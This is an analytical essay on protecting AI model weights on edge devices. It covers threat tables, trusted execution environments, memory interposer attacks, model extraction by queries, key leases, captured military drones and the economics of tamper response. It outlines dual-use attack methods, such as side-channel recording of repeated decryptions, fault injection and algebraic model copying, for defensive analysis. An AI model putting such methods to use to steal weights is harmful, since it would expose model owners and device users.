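Considering six actions for each pair adds 168 combinations, for a total of 216. Most pairs have no direct connection, so the engineers can skip them. If ten pairs are directly connected, the total is 48 + 60 = 108, a little more than twice the original 48.

Analysing each interface in detail would take far more work. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a language model listed five assets for one control interface inside an accelerator, including the data written through it and the logic that selects an address. Ten interfaces with five assets each would produce 300 combinations. The paper also warns that an attacker who controls paths to memory could expose the model's parameters, even though its table marks the assets only for integrity and availability.

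Engineers can save work by limiting close review to interfaces where one side has access that the other lacks, or where one supplier can change both sides. Checking for unequal access would have led them to the confused deputy, and checking for a shared supplier would have led them to HAMLOCK. Neither check would reliably find an attack by two colluding suppliers, or one that depends on three components. To find those, engineers would have to combine capabilities, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do.

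#### Defences at the interface

To prevent confused deputy attacks, the accelerator's driver or the main processor can check that an app may use each address in its commands. Danduri and Machiry tested a defence that checks addresses only when needed, and it added about 15% to the running time in a simulator. That is a modest slowdown for a phone that handles banking data, although it may differ on real chips.

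An IOMMU, which limits the accelerator's access to memory, can keep the accelerator away from the kernel, but if several apps share the same settings, it can't identify which of them sent a command. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that takes over a computer even with the IOMMU switched on, partly by exploiting flaws in the graphics drivers.

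*Network-on-Chip Firewall* (2014) tested a similar restriction against a circuit built to imitate a malicious graphics chip, which finds commands hidden in a displayed picture and writes data anywhere in memory. The firewall could block the circuit from writing to memory it had no legitimate need to reach. It wouldn't stop HAMLOCK, whose output circuit changes only a score that the accelerator is supposed to produce.

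Bhunia recommends inspecting the manufactured chip for added circuits and monitoring the model while it runs. Because HAMLOCK's model gives correct answers on an unaltered chip, the camera maker could also run the same model on another supplier's processor in the indoor lock controller, which would reject a stranger whom the camera had accepted. Every camera system would then need a second processor capable of running the model. For a front door, the money would probably be better spent on defences against a photograph held up to the lens.

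## Trusted execution environments that exclude physical attack

A developer who doesn't trust a device's operating system can keep the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Researchers have built several systems that do this on edge devices, but most of the systems' threat models exclude side channels and fault injection, even though the attacker often has physical access to the device.

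### How VECODI protects a model and its answers

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, a small version of Arm's TrustZone. TrustZone-M divides the chip into a Secure World, which holds keys and the start-up checks, and a Normal World for everything else. Normal World software can't read Secure World memory, and can call Secure World code only at fixed entry points.

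The whole model doesn't fit in the Secure World on the researchers' test board, because it takes up 76 KB and the Secure World has 64 KB of working memory. Running the model there would also add a lot of code to the Secure World, and a bug in that code could expose the keys stored beside it.

VECODI runs the model in a protected area of the Normal World instead. This works because the Secure World can change which memory counts as secure while the device is running:

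1. Before the device ships, the model's provider installs the code that reads the sensor and runs the model. The provider encrypts the part of the model it wants to keep secret, and gives the Secure World the decryption key and a fingerprint of the code and model.
2. The provider signs a permission that names a customer and limits how many times that customer may run the model.
3. At the start of a session, the Secure World checks the fingerprint, locks the area against Normal World software, and decrypts the secret part there.
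4. The customer sends a signed, numbered request. The Secure World checks it against the limit, switches off interrupts and unlocks the area.
5. The code reads the sensor and runs the model. No other software can interfere, because the chip has a single core and nothing can interrupt it.
6. The Secure World erases the working data, locks the area again and updates the count.
7. It signs a statement covering the code, the model, the request number and the answer, using a key that belongs to that device.

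The signed statement is a proof of execution. It identifies the software on the device, as attestation does, and also ties a particular answer to a completed run of that software. The recipient can check it without seeing the picture, which protects the user's privacy. The door camera's indoor lock controller could require such a proof before unlocking the door, so malware on the camera could no longer open it just by sending "match".

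| What Kiri and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra time to run the model | 0.83 ms on top of 1,161 ms (0.07%) |
| Time to sign the proof | 230 ms |
| Time to process a new permission | 457 ms |
| Time to start a session | 77 ms |
| Secure World code | 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 if the model ran there |

The 0.07% is relative to a system that also authenticates requests and signs its answers. Compared with a device that doesn't sign anything, the signature alone adds about 20%. The chip also ignores interrupts for more than a second during each run, which would be awkward for a device that has to react quickly to other events. Kiri and colleagues suggest an extension that would allow interrupts.

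In the VECODI experiments, only the last three layers, about half of the model, were encrypted, so anyone who reads the flash storage gets the rest. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2025) cites research showing that even some of a model's weights can reveal private information about its training data, particularly when the attacker combines them with public models. VECODI can also encrypt the whole model. The time to start a session grew in proportion to the size of the encrypted part, so encrypting all 76 KB should take roughly 140 ms. That delay is acceptable once per session, if the device has enough working memory.

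### Testing the exclusion on someone who holds the device

Kiri and colleagues assume a fairly strong attacker, who controls all Normal World software, can intercept and change messages, and may be working with the customer. This attacker also has physical access and can read the flash storage directly. But their threat model excludes side channels, fault injection, invasive changes to the hardware and denial of service. It also assumes that the Secure World's code has no vulnerabilities.

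The researchers exclude physical attacks because they consider them "orthogonal" to their work, meaning a separate problem that needs separate defences. This reasoning has some merit. A chip maker can add a glitch detector without changing VECODI's protocol, and 1,500 lines of code are easier to harden against faults than 35,000. Researchers also have to limit a paper's scope, because they would probably never publish one that had to solve every problem.

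The problems overlap, though, because VECODI's limit on how many times the model can run also limits how many power measurements an attacker can take while it runs. Batina and colleagues needed about 10,000 measurements per weight for one network, so a limit of 1,000 runs would be a serious obstacle to that method.

However, the limit doesn't apply to starting a session. In the published design, Normal World software can start and end sessions as often as it likes, and the chip decrypts the secret layers with the same key each time. Starting and ending a session takes 79 ms, so an attacker could record 10,000 decryptions in about 13 minutes. If those recordings revealed the key, the attacker could decrypt the copy of the model they had read from flash. Nobody appears to have tried this on VECODI, and it might fail. But the attack combines starting sessions repeatedly, which the threat model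 allows, with recording the decryptions, which it excludes, so defending only against the first doesn't show that the AI model is safe.

Faults could also undo the protocol's own protections. A fault that made the chip skip the Secure World's check of the number of runs against the limit would allow more queries. An attacker who extracted the device's signing key could forge proofs for answers the model never gave. Kiri and colleagues cite three works when they mention separate countermeasures, including the multiple-glitch attack on TrustZone-M by Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi.

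Some physical actions don't need a laboratory at all:

| What the holder does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reads the flash storage | The holder gets the unencrypted layers, but only ciphertext for the others |
| Resets the chip while the model is loaded | Decrypted data may remain in Normal World memory |
| Disconnects the camera and sends pictures down its cable | The device signs a valid proof for whatever picture it received |
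| Holds a photograph up to the lens | The same |

Kiri and colleagues identify the reset problem and propose that the Secure World clear the leftover data at start-up. They don't discuss the cable. Their demonstration receives pictures over a simple serial connection, and the proof confirms that the right code read that connection but can't confirm that a camera was on the other end.

A team using VECODI in the door camera should therefore include each exclusion in the assumptions it records in the last step of the threat analysis, and keep the corresponding rows of the table open. The team can enter "Protected by a TEE" for malware that reads the model, but not for power measurements or voltage glitches.

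### Similar exclusions in other systems

On larger processors, developers have to rewrite a program before it can run in TrustZone. To address this, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, 2026) compile the model to WebAssembly, a portable program format, and run it in the TEE of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin. The distributor burns a secret into fuses in the chip. Only the TEE can read this secret, which it uses to derive the model's decryption key, so the device can start without an internet connection.

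On a set of general calculations, WebAssembly was 22% slower than a program written specially for the TEE. An image classifier was about 6% slower in the TEE than the same WebAssembly program outside it. Neither figure includes the full slowdown from moving an ordinary program into the TEE. The classifier ran twice as fast when it was native code outside the TEE, and the version inside can't use the graphics processor or more than one thread.

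Abdollahi and colleagues studied Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), which protects whole virtual machines, called realms, from the device's operating system. A realm can be much larger than a typical TrustZone program, and the researchers ran models with up to about 1.1 billion weights in one. Running a model in a realm took 17 to 22% more instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. No CCA hardware was available, so the researchers counted instructions on Arm's simulator. They caution that running times on a real chip may differ.

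The paper also measures whether hiding the weights makes membership inference harder. An attacker who could see the weights correctly judged whether an example had been in the training data 79% of the time on average, compared with 70% for one who could see only the model's answers. Guessing would presumably be right 50% of the time. The paper reports the average reduction as 8.3 percentage points, but its table of results gives 8.6, because one total omits a value. In 3 of the 18 comparisons, the attacker did better without the weights. So the realm gave the training data some protection, but an attacker could still learn a good deal about it from the model's answers.

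Other researchers save time by keeping most of the calculation outside the TEE, in disguised form. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, have the TEE multiply the weights by random matrices before handing them to the graphics processor. A single weight illustrates the idea. Suppose the secret weight is 3, and the TEE picks the random numbers 2 and 5:

Disguised weight = 2 × 3 × 5 = 30

For an input of 4, the TEE sends 4 / 5 = 0.8 to the graphics processor, which returns 30 × 0.8 = 24. The TEE divides this by 2 to get 12, the same as 3 × 4, and the graphics processor never receives the 3 or the 4.

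Amulet disguises the other parts of a network by related methods and uses the TEE only twice for each input. The protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones, but were 8 to 9 times faster than models running entirely in the TEE. In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) use a similar approach for image models, mixing real and decoy parts. They claim 16% less overhead than comparable methods, but the abstract still has a drafting note beside that number to insert the actual value.

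| System | What the attacker can do | What the researchers exclude or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Kiri and colleagues | Control Normal World software; read flash | No side channels, faults or invasive changes |
| Vandenberghe and colleagues | Control the operating system and everything that enters or leaves the TEE | No side channels, faults, supply-chain attacks or invasive physical attacks |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Control the operating system and other ordinary software | No physical attacks or side channels |
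| Mao and colleagues | Control everything outside the TEE, including memory; send unlimited queries | Nobody can read the TEE's memory |
| Zheng and colleagues | See everything outside the TEE; have up to 10% of the training data | The TEE is perfectly secure |

Disguising the model makes the assumption about the TEE more important. The graphics processor's memory contains every weight in disguised form, so an attacker who extracted the random matrices from the TEE could recover the whole model.

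### Three attacks on the memory of servers

Vandenberghe and colleagues list Battering RAM and TEE.fail among the attacks that are out of scope. Both target servers, whose TEEs encrypt data before sending it to separate memory modules. An attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, where it can read or change the signals on the memory bus.

The encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose an address can hold only 0 or 1, and the attacker sees that 0 appears as 7F and 1 as C2. Whenever 7F appears again, the attacker knows that the address holds 0. If a program handles a secret in small pieces, the attacker may be able to work out the secret from a dictionary of such pairs, without finding the encryption key.

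| Attack (2025) | Memory type | What the interposer does | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | Reading and writing of protected memory on Intel servers; backdoors in AMD virtual machines |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | Attestation keys on Intel servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Attestation keys on newer Intel servers; secrets on AMD ones |

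The Hacker News (2025) describes Battering RAM as a $50 attack. TEE.fail needs less than $1,000 of equipment, which a hobbyist can buy second-hand. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That requirement is a weak limit on the attack, because these TEEs are supposed to be safe even from the person who runs the server. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that they are meant to protect data even when an attacker fully controls the machine's software.

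A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen data key. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that it lets an attacker pass off unprotected software as running in genuine Intel hardware. Using keys extracted through TEE.fail, researchers ran work on a graphics processor outside any TEE while passing the checks for NVIDIA's Confidential Computing. A company that sent its model to such a machine would receive valid evidence of protection while exposing the weights to the attacker.

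The chip makers said their products do not promise protection against these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its position on the two earlier attacks and says its type of memory encryption was never meant to protect against someone with an interposer. The Hacker News reports that Arm gave a similar answer about Battering RAM. Arm's answer matters more for edge devices because so many of them use Arm designs.

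Software updates can't fix Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically. This advice is sensible for a company with a locked data centre, but if the attacker is the customer, the maker of a door camera can't follow it.

### How much of this applies to edge chips

An interposer made for a server's memory slot won't fit most edge devices, which usually have their memory soldered to the board or stacked on the processor. Reaching the memory signals on these devices takes more skill, but an attacker who does so can read the weights directly with a probe unless the chip encrypts its memory. TrustZone doesn't prevent this, because it works by blocking forbidden requests to memory and a probe on the wires doesn't make any requests.

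| Device | Where the decrypted weights are | What a probe on the memory bus could read |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, such as VECODI's | Inside the chip | Nothing, as there is no external memory bus |
| Phone or edge computer without memory encryption | Separate memory chips | The weights |
| Server with a TEE | Removable modules, encrypted | Ciphertext that repeats |

VECODI is therefore safe from this kind of attack because of the chip it runs on, although its threat model doesn't guarantee this. It would lose that protection if a developer moved the design to a larger processor with external memory.

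*Tessera* shows that a threat model can include some physical attacks and exclude others. Its attacker can probe the memory bus, or cool the memory chips and read what they still hold after a restart. As a defence, it proposes a small circuit between the memory and the accelerator that decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator needs them, so the external memory holds only ciphertext.

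In an experiment on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an attacker with ordinary administrator rights recovered every weight of three models from the shared memory without exploiting any flaw, which shows why such a defence is needed. The defence is projected to reduce memory speed by 1.6%, but this figure comes from calculations and measurements on existing hardware, since nobody has built the chip. Its threat model still excludes side channels and fault injection.

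"Physical attack" is therefore too broad a category to exclude in one line, as it was for CVSS. A useful exclusion names the specific action, because reading flash, probing the memory bus, measuring power, disturbing the chip and opening its package need different equipment, and a designer can decide on each separately.

### What a perfect TEE leaves open

Even if nobody could ever read the TEE's contents, the device would still have to give answers, and an attacker can use these to build a copy. For simple models, this takes only some algebra. A logistic regression model multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the conversion:

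ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

With two inputs there are three unknown numbers, so three queries are enough:

| Inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ | Probability returned | ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 | *b* = −1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | *w*₁ = 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = 0.5 |

Tramèr and colleagues used this idea in 2016 to copy a model on Amazon's machine-learning service that recognised handwritten digits. They needed 650 queries, and their copy had 100% fidelity, meaning it gave the same answers as the original. At VECODI's speed, including the time to sign each answer, 650 queries would take about 15 minutes.

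That was a very simple model. An attacker can't usually solve a deep network in this way and has to train a copy on its answers instead, which takes many more queries and gives a less exact result. Amulet's TEE also makes each query reveal less by hiding the probabilities and returning only the final answer, such as the name of a class. But Mao and colleagues assume the attacker can send any number of queries, and say they don't try to prevent this kind of copying. They aim to stop the attacker from learning anything beyond what the answers reveal.

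Of these systems, VECODI deals with the problem most directly, by limiting how often a customer can run the model. Kiri and colleagues leave the provider to choose the limit, which is difficult. A door camera that checks 50 faces a day needs more than 18,000 runs a year. A competitor who bought ten cameras and used them all for extraction could make 180,000 queries a year without exceeding the limit. If the provider set the limit low enough to prevent this, the camera would stop recognising its owners.

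The limit works better for a device that rarely runs its model, such as a medical instrument that makes a few dozen measurements a month. It also works better if the provider renews the permission in small amounts and looks for odd patterns of use, though the device must then be in regular contact with the provider.

### Releasing the weights only to an approved device

A proposal that Microsoft published in September 2026 also relies on regular contact. As in NVIDIA's scheme, a device gets the model's decryption key only if it sends acceptable evidence. Microsoft treats the release of the key as a lease that the device has to renew. The lease expires if fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state, for example because somebody has changed the firmware.

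This prevents some attacks that a single check at start-up would miss. It can't undo the copying of weights that an attacker already has, so it protects future versions of a model better than the current one. An attacker who extracted the attestation key from one device, as WireTap and TEE.fail did on servers, could also keep sending valid evidence from a machine they fully controlled. An attacker who measures a device's power use leaves no trace in the evidence. Microsoft recommends physical controls for threats that attestation's software measurements can't detect, which again assumes that the owner can guard the device's location.

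Microsoft says devices that lose their connection have to carry out their own checks, and should postpone risky operations when they can't produce acceptable evidence. The length of the lease is a compromise. A one-day lease would stop the door camera from recognising faces on the second day of an internet failure, but a 90-day lease would let a camera that the maker had decided to block keep working for up to 90 days if somebody kept it offline.

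Vandenberghe and colleagues' device, by contrast, never needs permission after its first setup, because the key is in its fuses. It works anywhere, but the distributor cannot withdraw the key from a device that somebody keeps offline. In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, the realm has to prove its identity over the internet before it receives the model, and can then enforce an expiry date by itself. For a door camera, a lease of a few weeks seems reasonable, with an ordinary door key or keypad for people whose internet is down for longer.

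### Hardware built to hold weights

The remaining option is to build hardware that resists physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores a model's weights and does all the calculations with them. The proposal is part of an agenda by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations. The experts they consulted ranked the proposal eighth in importance.

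TEEs share a processor with a lot of other software, and the agenda argues that they were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. The proposed module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Its owner could write the weights into it once, and after that it would only accept inputs and return outputs. Fixed circuits would keep the weights separate from the memory used for inputs and results. If the module detected tampering, it would erase its secrets. Its designers would also have to protect it against power and electromagnetic measurements, which the TEE studies do not cover.

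Nobody has built a module that resists tampering by states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing the tamper resistance, and expect the complete module to be several years from production. They aim to keep the performance loss below 10%.

The proposal is meant for the most advanced models in very sensitive places. It contains what amounts to a full graphics processor, so it would be far too expensive for a door camera. A cheaper device could still use parts of it. The maker could choose a chip with built-in glitch detectors and enough internal memory to hold the whole model, so that the decrypted weights never cross the circuit board.

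Even the finished module would have to return answers, which an attacker could use to copy the model. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving less detail in each answer, adding a little random noise, and watching for suspicious series of queries. They describe this kind of copying as an open problem for many uses of AI, and say researchers have to solve it before the module can deliver its full benefit.

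## Lost, stolen and captured devices

Most attacks on a device's hardware take time, and someone who finds, steals or captures a device can work on it for as long as they want. The best-documented recent cases come from Ukraine, where specialists take apart Russian drones that carry small AI computers.

### What investigators found in captured drones

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the components of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said can use AI to search for and choose targets. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop board with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module. The drone had only one satellite navigation module, so the service assumed that it navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. *Ukrainian intelligence details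 Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) adds that the photographs were probably on a 128 GB solid-state drive. Neither account mentions anyone extracting a model.

Investigators learned more from the Molniya, a cheaper drone. One of them killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian officials said that the Jetson Orin inside it was not encrypted. Experts could view the terrain images and examine the code, which showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted. Neither report says that anyone copied the weights.

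| Weapon | Computer | What investigators reported about the software |
|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin | Probably navigates by stored terrain images |
| Molniya drone | Jetson Orin | Terrain images and target types, read from the module |
| S-71 cruise missile | Jetson Orin | May use AI |
| Geran-5 K5-K drone | Coke Pi, similar to a Raspberry Pi | Compares camera images with stored reference images |

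The missile entry comes from Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026), which infers the possible use of AI from the module alone. The Geran-5 entry comes from a newer official teardown, described in UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured*. The Geran-5 may not contain a trained model, since comparing two images doesn't necessarily require one.

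The Molniya case shows that a captor can learn something useful without the weights. Anyone who knows that a drone looks for propane tanks can try to disguise them. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, though it doesn't say that the idea came from the captured modules. A threat table for a drone should therefore have separate rows for the weights, the list of targets and the stored images.

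Attack drones sometimes survive, though their designers might expect the explosion to destroy all of this. Some of the Molniyas failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza, and the Geran-5 came down almost undamaged in a field.

### Which protections work offline

The Canadian edge AI guidance of July 2026 recommends several protections for models on devices that may be lost or stolen. The table applies five of them to the door camera.

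| Protection | Threat it addresses | Does it work while the camera is offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the model | Someone replaces the stored model or an update | Yes, but the camera won't learn that the maker has withdrawn a signing key |
| Bind the encryption to one device | Someone copies the encrypted file and uses it elsewhere | Yes |
| Cryptographic erasure | Someone reads a discarded camera's storage | Yes, if the owner or a sensor can trigger it on the camera |
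| Remote wipe | Someone reads a stolen camera's storage | No |
| Revocation | Someone uses a stolen camera's credentials | Yes, if whatever checks the credentials knows about the revocation |

Binding a model to one device protects it much better against copying than against capture of the device. The camera encrypts the model's key with a secret that exists only in its own chip, and stores the result beside the encrypted model. A counterfeiter who copies the whole flash chip into another camera gets nothing usable, because the second camera has a different secret. But the original camera will still decrypt the model for whoever switches it on. A door camera can't prevent this by requiring a passcode, as a phone can, because it has to restart by itself after a power cut.

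Cryptographic erasure destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. Overwriting a 128 GB drive at 500 MB a second would take more than four minutes, but a chip can erase a 32-byte key almost instantly. The method works only if the data was encrypted from the start and no other copy of the key exists. It would not have worked on the Molniya modules, which had no encryption.

A remote wipe works only if the command reaches the device. The door camera loses the household's Wi-Fi when a burglar carries it down the street, and a more careful thief would switch it off first. The Molniyas had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The V2U had a mobile modem, but its SIM card was from a Ukrainian carrier, so a wipe command would have had to cross the enemy's network. A device can instead erase itself after a set time without contact, but a long internet outage would then also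 erase it.

Revocation protects other systems from the stolen device. If the indoor lock controller accepts only authenticated messages, the door camera must hold a key for producing them, so this defence creates a new asset to protect. A burglar who steals the camera and extracts the key could come back and open the door. The household should be able to remove the camera from the lock controller's list of trusted devices without the internet or the maker's help.

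In separate guidance on drones, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that attackers may steal encryption mechanisms, images and the operator's location, and describes ways to deceive a drone's AI. The guidance doesn't mention theft of the model from a captured drone. It suggests moving sensitive data by SD card instead of through the cloud, but anyone who finds the drone can take the card, so the data on it needs encryption.

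### Erasing the keys when someone opens the case

A device can respond to tampering without waiting for a command. In a typical design, a battery powers a small memory that holds the key. The tamper sensor may be a switch under the lid or a mesh of fine wires around the electronics. If someone opens the lid or cuts a wire, the circuit erases the key, even when the rest of the device is off.

The main US government standard for equipment that stores keys and encrypts data is FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Its requirements cover physical security, side channels and the management of keys and similar secrets, among other areas. AMD's *Physical Security* explains how the two highest of the standard's four levels differ:

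| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to tampering | Erase all unprotected keys and similar secrets immediately | The same, with sensors covering the whole enclosure |
| Abnormal conditions, such as extreme voltage or temperature | Built-in protection, or tests showing that security holds | Built-in protection |
| Fault injection | No specific protection | Specific protection |

The standard applies to the module that holds the keys, which may be only a small part of an AI device. If the door camera's key store meets the standard but the accelerator uses separate memory, erasing the key leaves the decrypted weights in that memory. The camera also has to clear the memory or cut its power, though a thief who has cooled the memory chips may still be able to read them for a while after the power is cut.

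US defence policy combines tamper response with deterring attackers, impeding them and detecting tampering, according to the Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper*. The department's directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last changed in December 2020) sets the policy for protecting "critical program information", roughly the technology that gives a weapon its advantage. The policy covers weapons that the United States sells abroad or no longer controls, according to AcqNotes' *Anti Tamper*.

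The stated aim is to "prevent and/or delay" exploitation, and delay can be enough in a war. Researchers at a Ukrainian defence institution told the Kyiv Independent that an effective countermeasure to a Russian drone usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify the drone again after two or three (*Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*). The time during which a captor can benefit is roughly:

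Useful time = time the model stays in service − time to get past the protection − time to develop a countermeasure

Suppose a captured model will stay in service for eight more months and the captor needs five to develop a countermeasure. Without anti-tamper protection, the captor can use the countermeasure for three months. Protection that delays the captor by three months would remove that benefit. The same delay would matter little to a competitor that wants to use a door camera's weights in its own products for years.

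### When erasing the keys costs more than it saves

Tamper response protects confidentiality but reduces availability. A hard knock, a faulty sensor or a vandal with no interest in the model can erase a working camera's keys. An expected-loss calculation shows when the added confidentiality is worth the lost availability.

The maker has 100,000 cameras in use and a model worth $2 million. Each year there is a 10% chance that a competitor tries to steal the model. Without tamper response, the attempt always succeeds, so the expected loss is 10% × $2 million = $200,000 a year.

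With tamper response, each attempt on a camera fails 80% of the time, but the competitor can buy another camera and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, with three cameras and 89% with ten.

False alarms erase 0.5% of the cameras each year, and people deliberately trigger another 0.2%. Restoring a camera costs $150.

| Expected yearly loss | No response | Response; competitor buys 3 cameras | Response; competitor buys 10 cameras |
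|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | $200,000 | $98,000 | $179,000 |
| False alarms | $0 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Deliberate triggering | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | **$200,000** | **$203,000** | **$284,000** |

On these figures, the maker would do slightly better without the response, and much better if it expected a persistent competitor. In general, the response is worthwhile if

*q* × *e* × *M* > *n* × (*f* + *d*) × *A*

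Here *q* is the chance that someone tries to steal the model, *e* is the proportion of thefts the response prevents, and *M* is the model's value. The number of cameras is *n*, the rates of false alarms and deliberate triggering are *f* and *d*, and the cost of restoring a camera is *A*.

All the cameras share one model, so adding cameras raises the cost of protecting it with tamper response but not the benefit. Face templates differ from camera to camera, so for them both the benefit and the cost grow with the number of cameras. A burglar who wants one household's templates also gets only one attempt. Tamper response therefore suits data unique to each device better than a model that every device shares.

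The maker could reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree. If the sensors fail independently, false alarms almost disappear, but the response stops only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of attempts. The total falls to about $178,000 if a competitor buys three cameras, which is better than having no response, but it is about $228,000 if the competitor buys ten, which is worse than having none. The sensors may not be independent, since one hard knock could set off both.

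Money is a poor measure where a sudden failure could hurt someone. A medical instrument that erased its model during treatment might do more harm than a stolen model would. Where AI affects physical equipment, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends identifying the worst outcome if the AI fails and confirming that a safe fallback works without it. This is easy for the door camera, which can still work as a doorbell after erasing its model and templates.

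### What changes after the design is finished

Engineers usually make a threat table before a product goes on sale, when every device is new and has a known owner, so some of the table's assumptions later become false.

| Event | What the original table may have assumed | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The keys get older | The maker's signing key is secret | The chance of a leak has accumulated |
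| The tamper battery runs down | False alarms are rare | Many cameras may erase their keys in the same year |
| The owner sells the camera | The administrator lives in the house | The seller may still have access, and the buyer may get the seller's face templates |
| The owner throws it away | An attacker has to buy or steal a camera | Anyone can take one from the rubbish, and nobody will report it missing |
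| The maker ends updates | The maker will fix new flaws | Every new flaw stays open |

If a signing key has a 2% chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends short-lived credentials that devices replace automatically. This limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but a camera switched on after two years in a drawer may have credentials that no server accepts. The maker needs a safe way to readmit it, and that process should have its own row in the threat model because a thief could try to use it too.

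For disposal, the guidance recommends wiping the device, verifying the result, keeping a record and revoking the credentials. It also warns about machine accounts that stay active after an organisation has retired the device. A company with an IT department can follow this procedure, but a household probably won't. The camera's maker could help by adding an erase button that works without an account or an internet connection. The button should require opening the door or entering a code, so that a visitor can't use it.

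Resale can also put a product in the hands of someone its maker never considered. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orin modules are consumer products not designed for military use, that many resellers offer them used, and that it can't track them after sale. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists four Russian weapons that contain these modules.

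Revoking a stolen device, like ending a key lease, has no effect on weights the thief has already copied, so the problem can look solved when it is not. The table should record the revocation beside the threat to the maker's servers and list the stolen weights as a continuing loss until the model is no longer worth using and no camera still runs it.

The Canadian drone guidance recommends a threat assessment before an organisation deploys a drone. The edge AI guidance also recommends keeping an up-to-date inventory, with a review when there are new AI capabilities. The door camera's maker should add other triggers for review, such as a reported theft, a leaked key, a new model or the end of updates. It should also schedule the next review, because a battery can run down without anyone reporting it.
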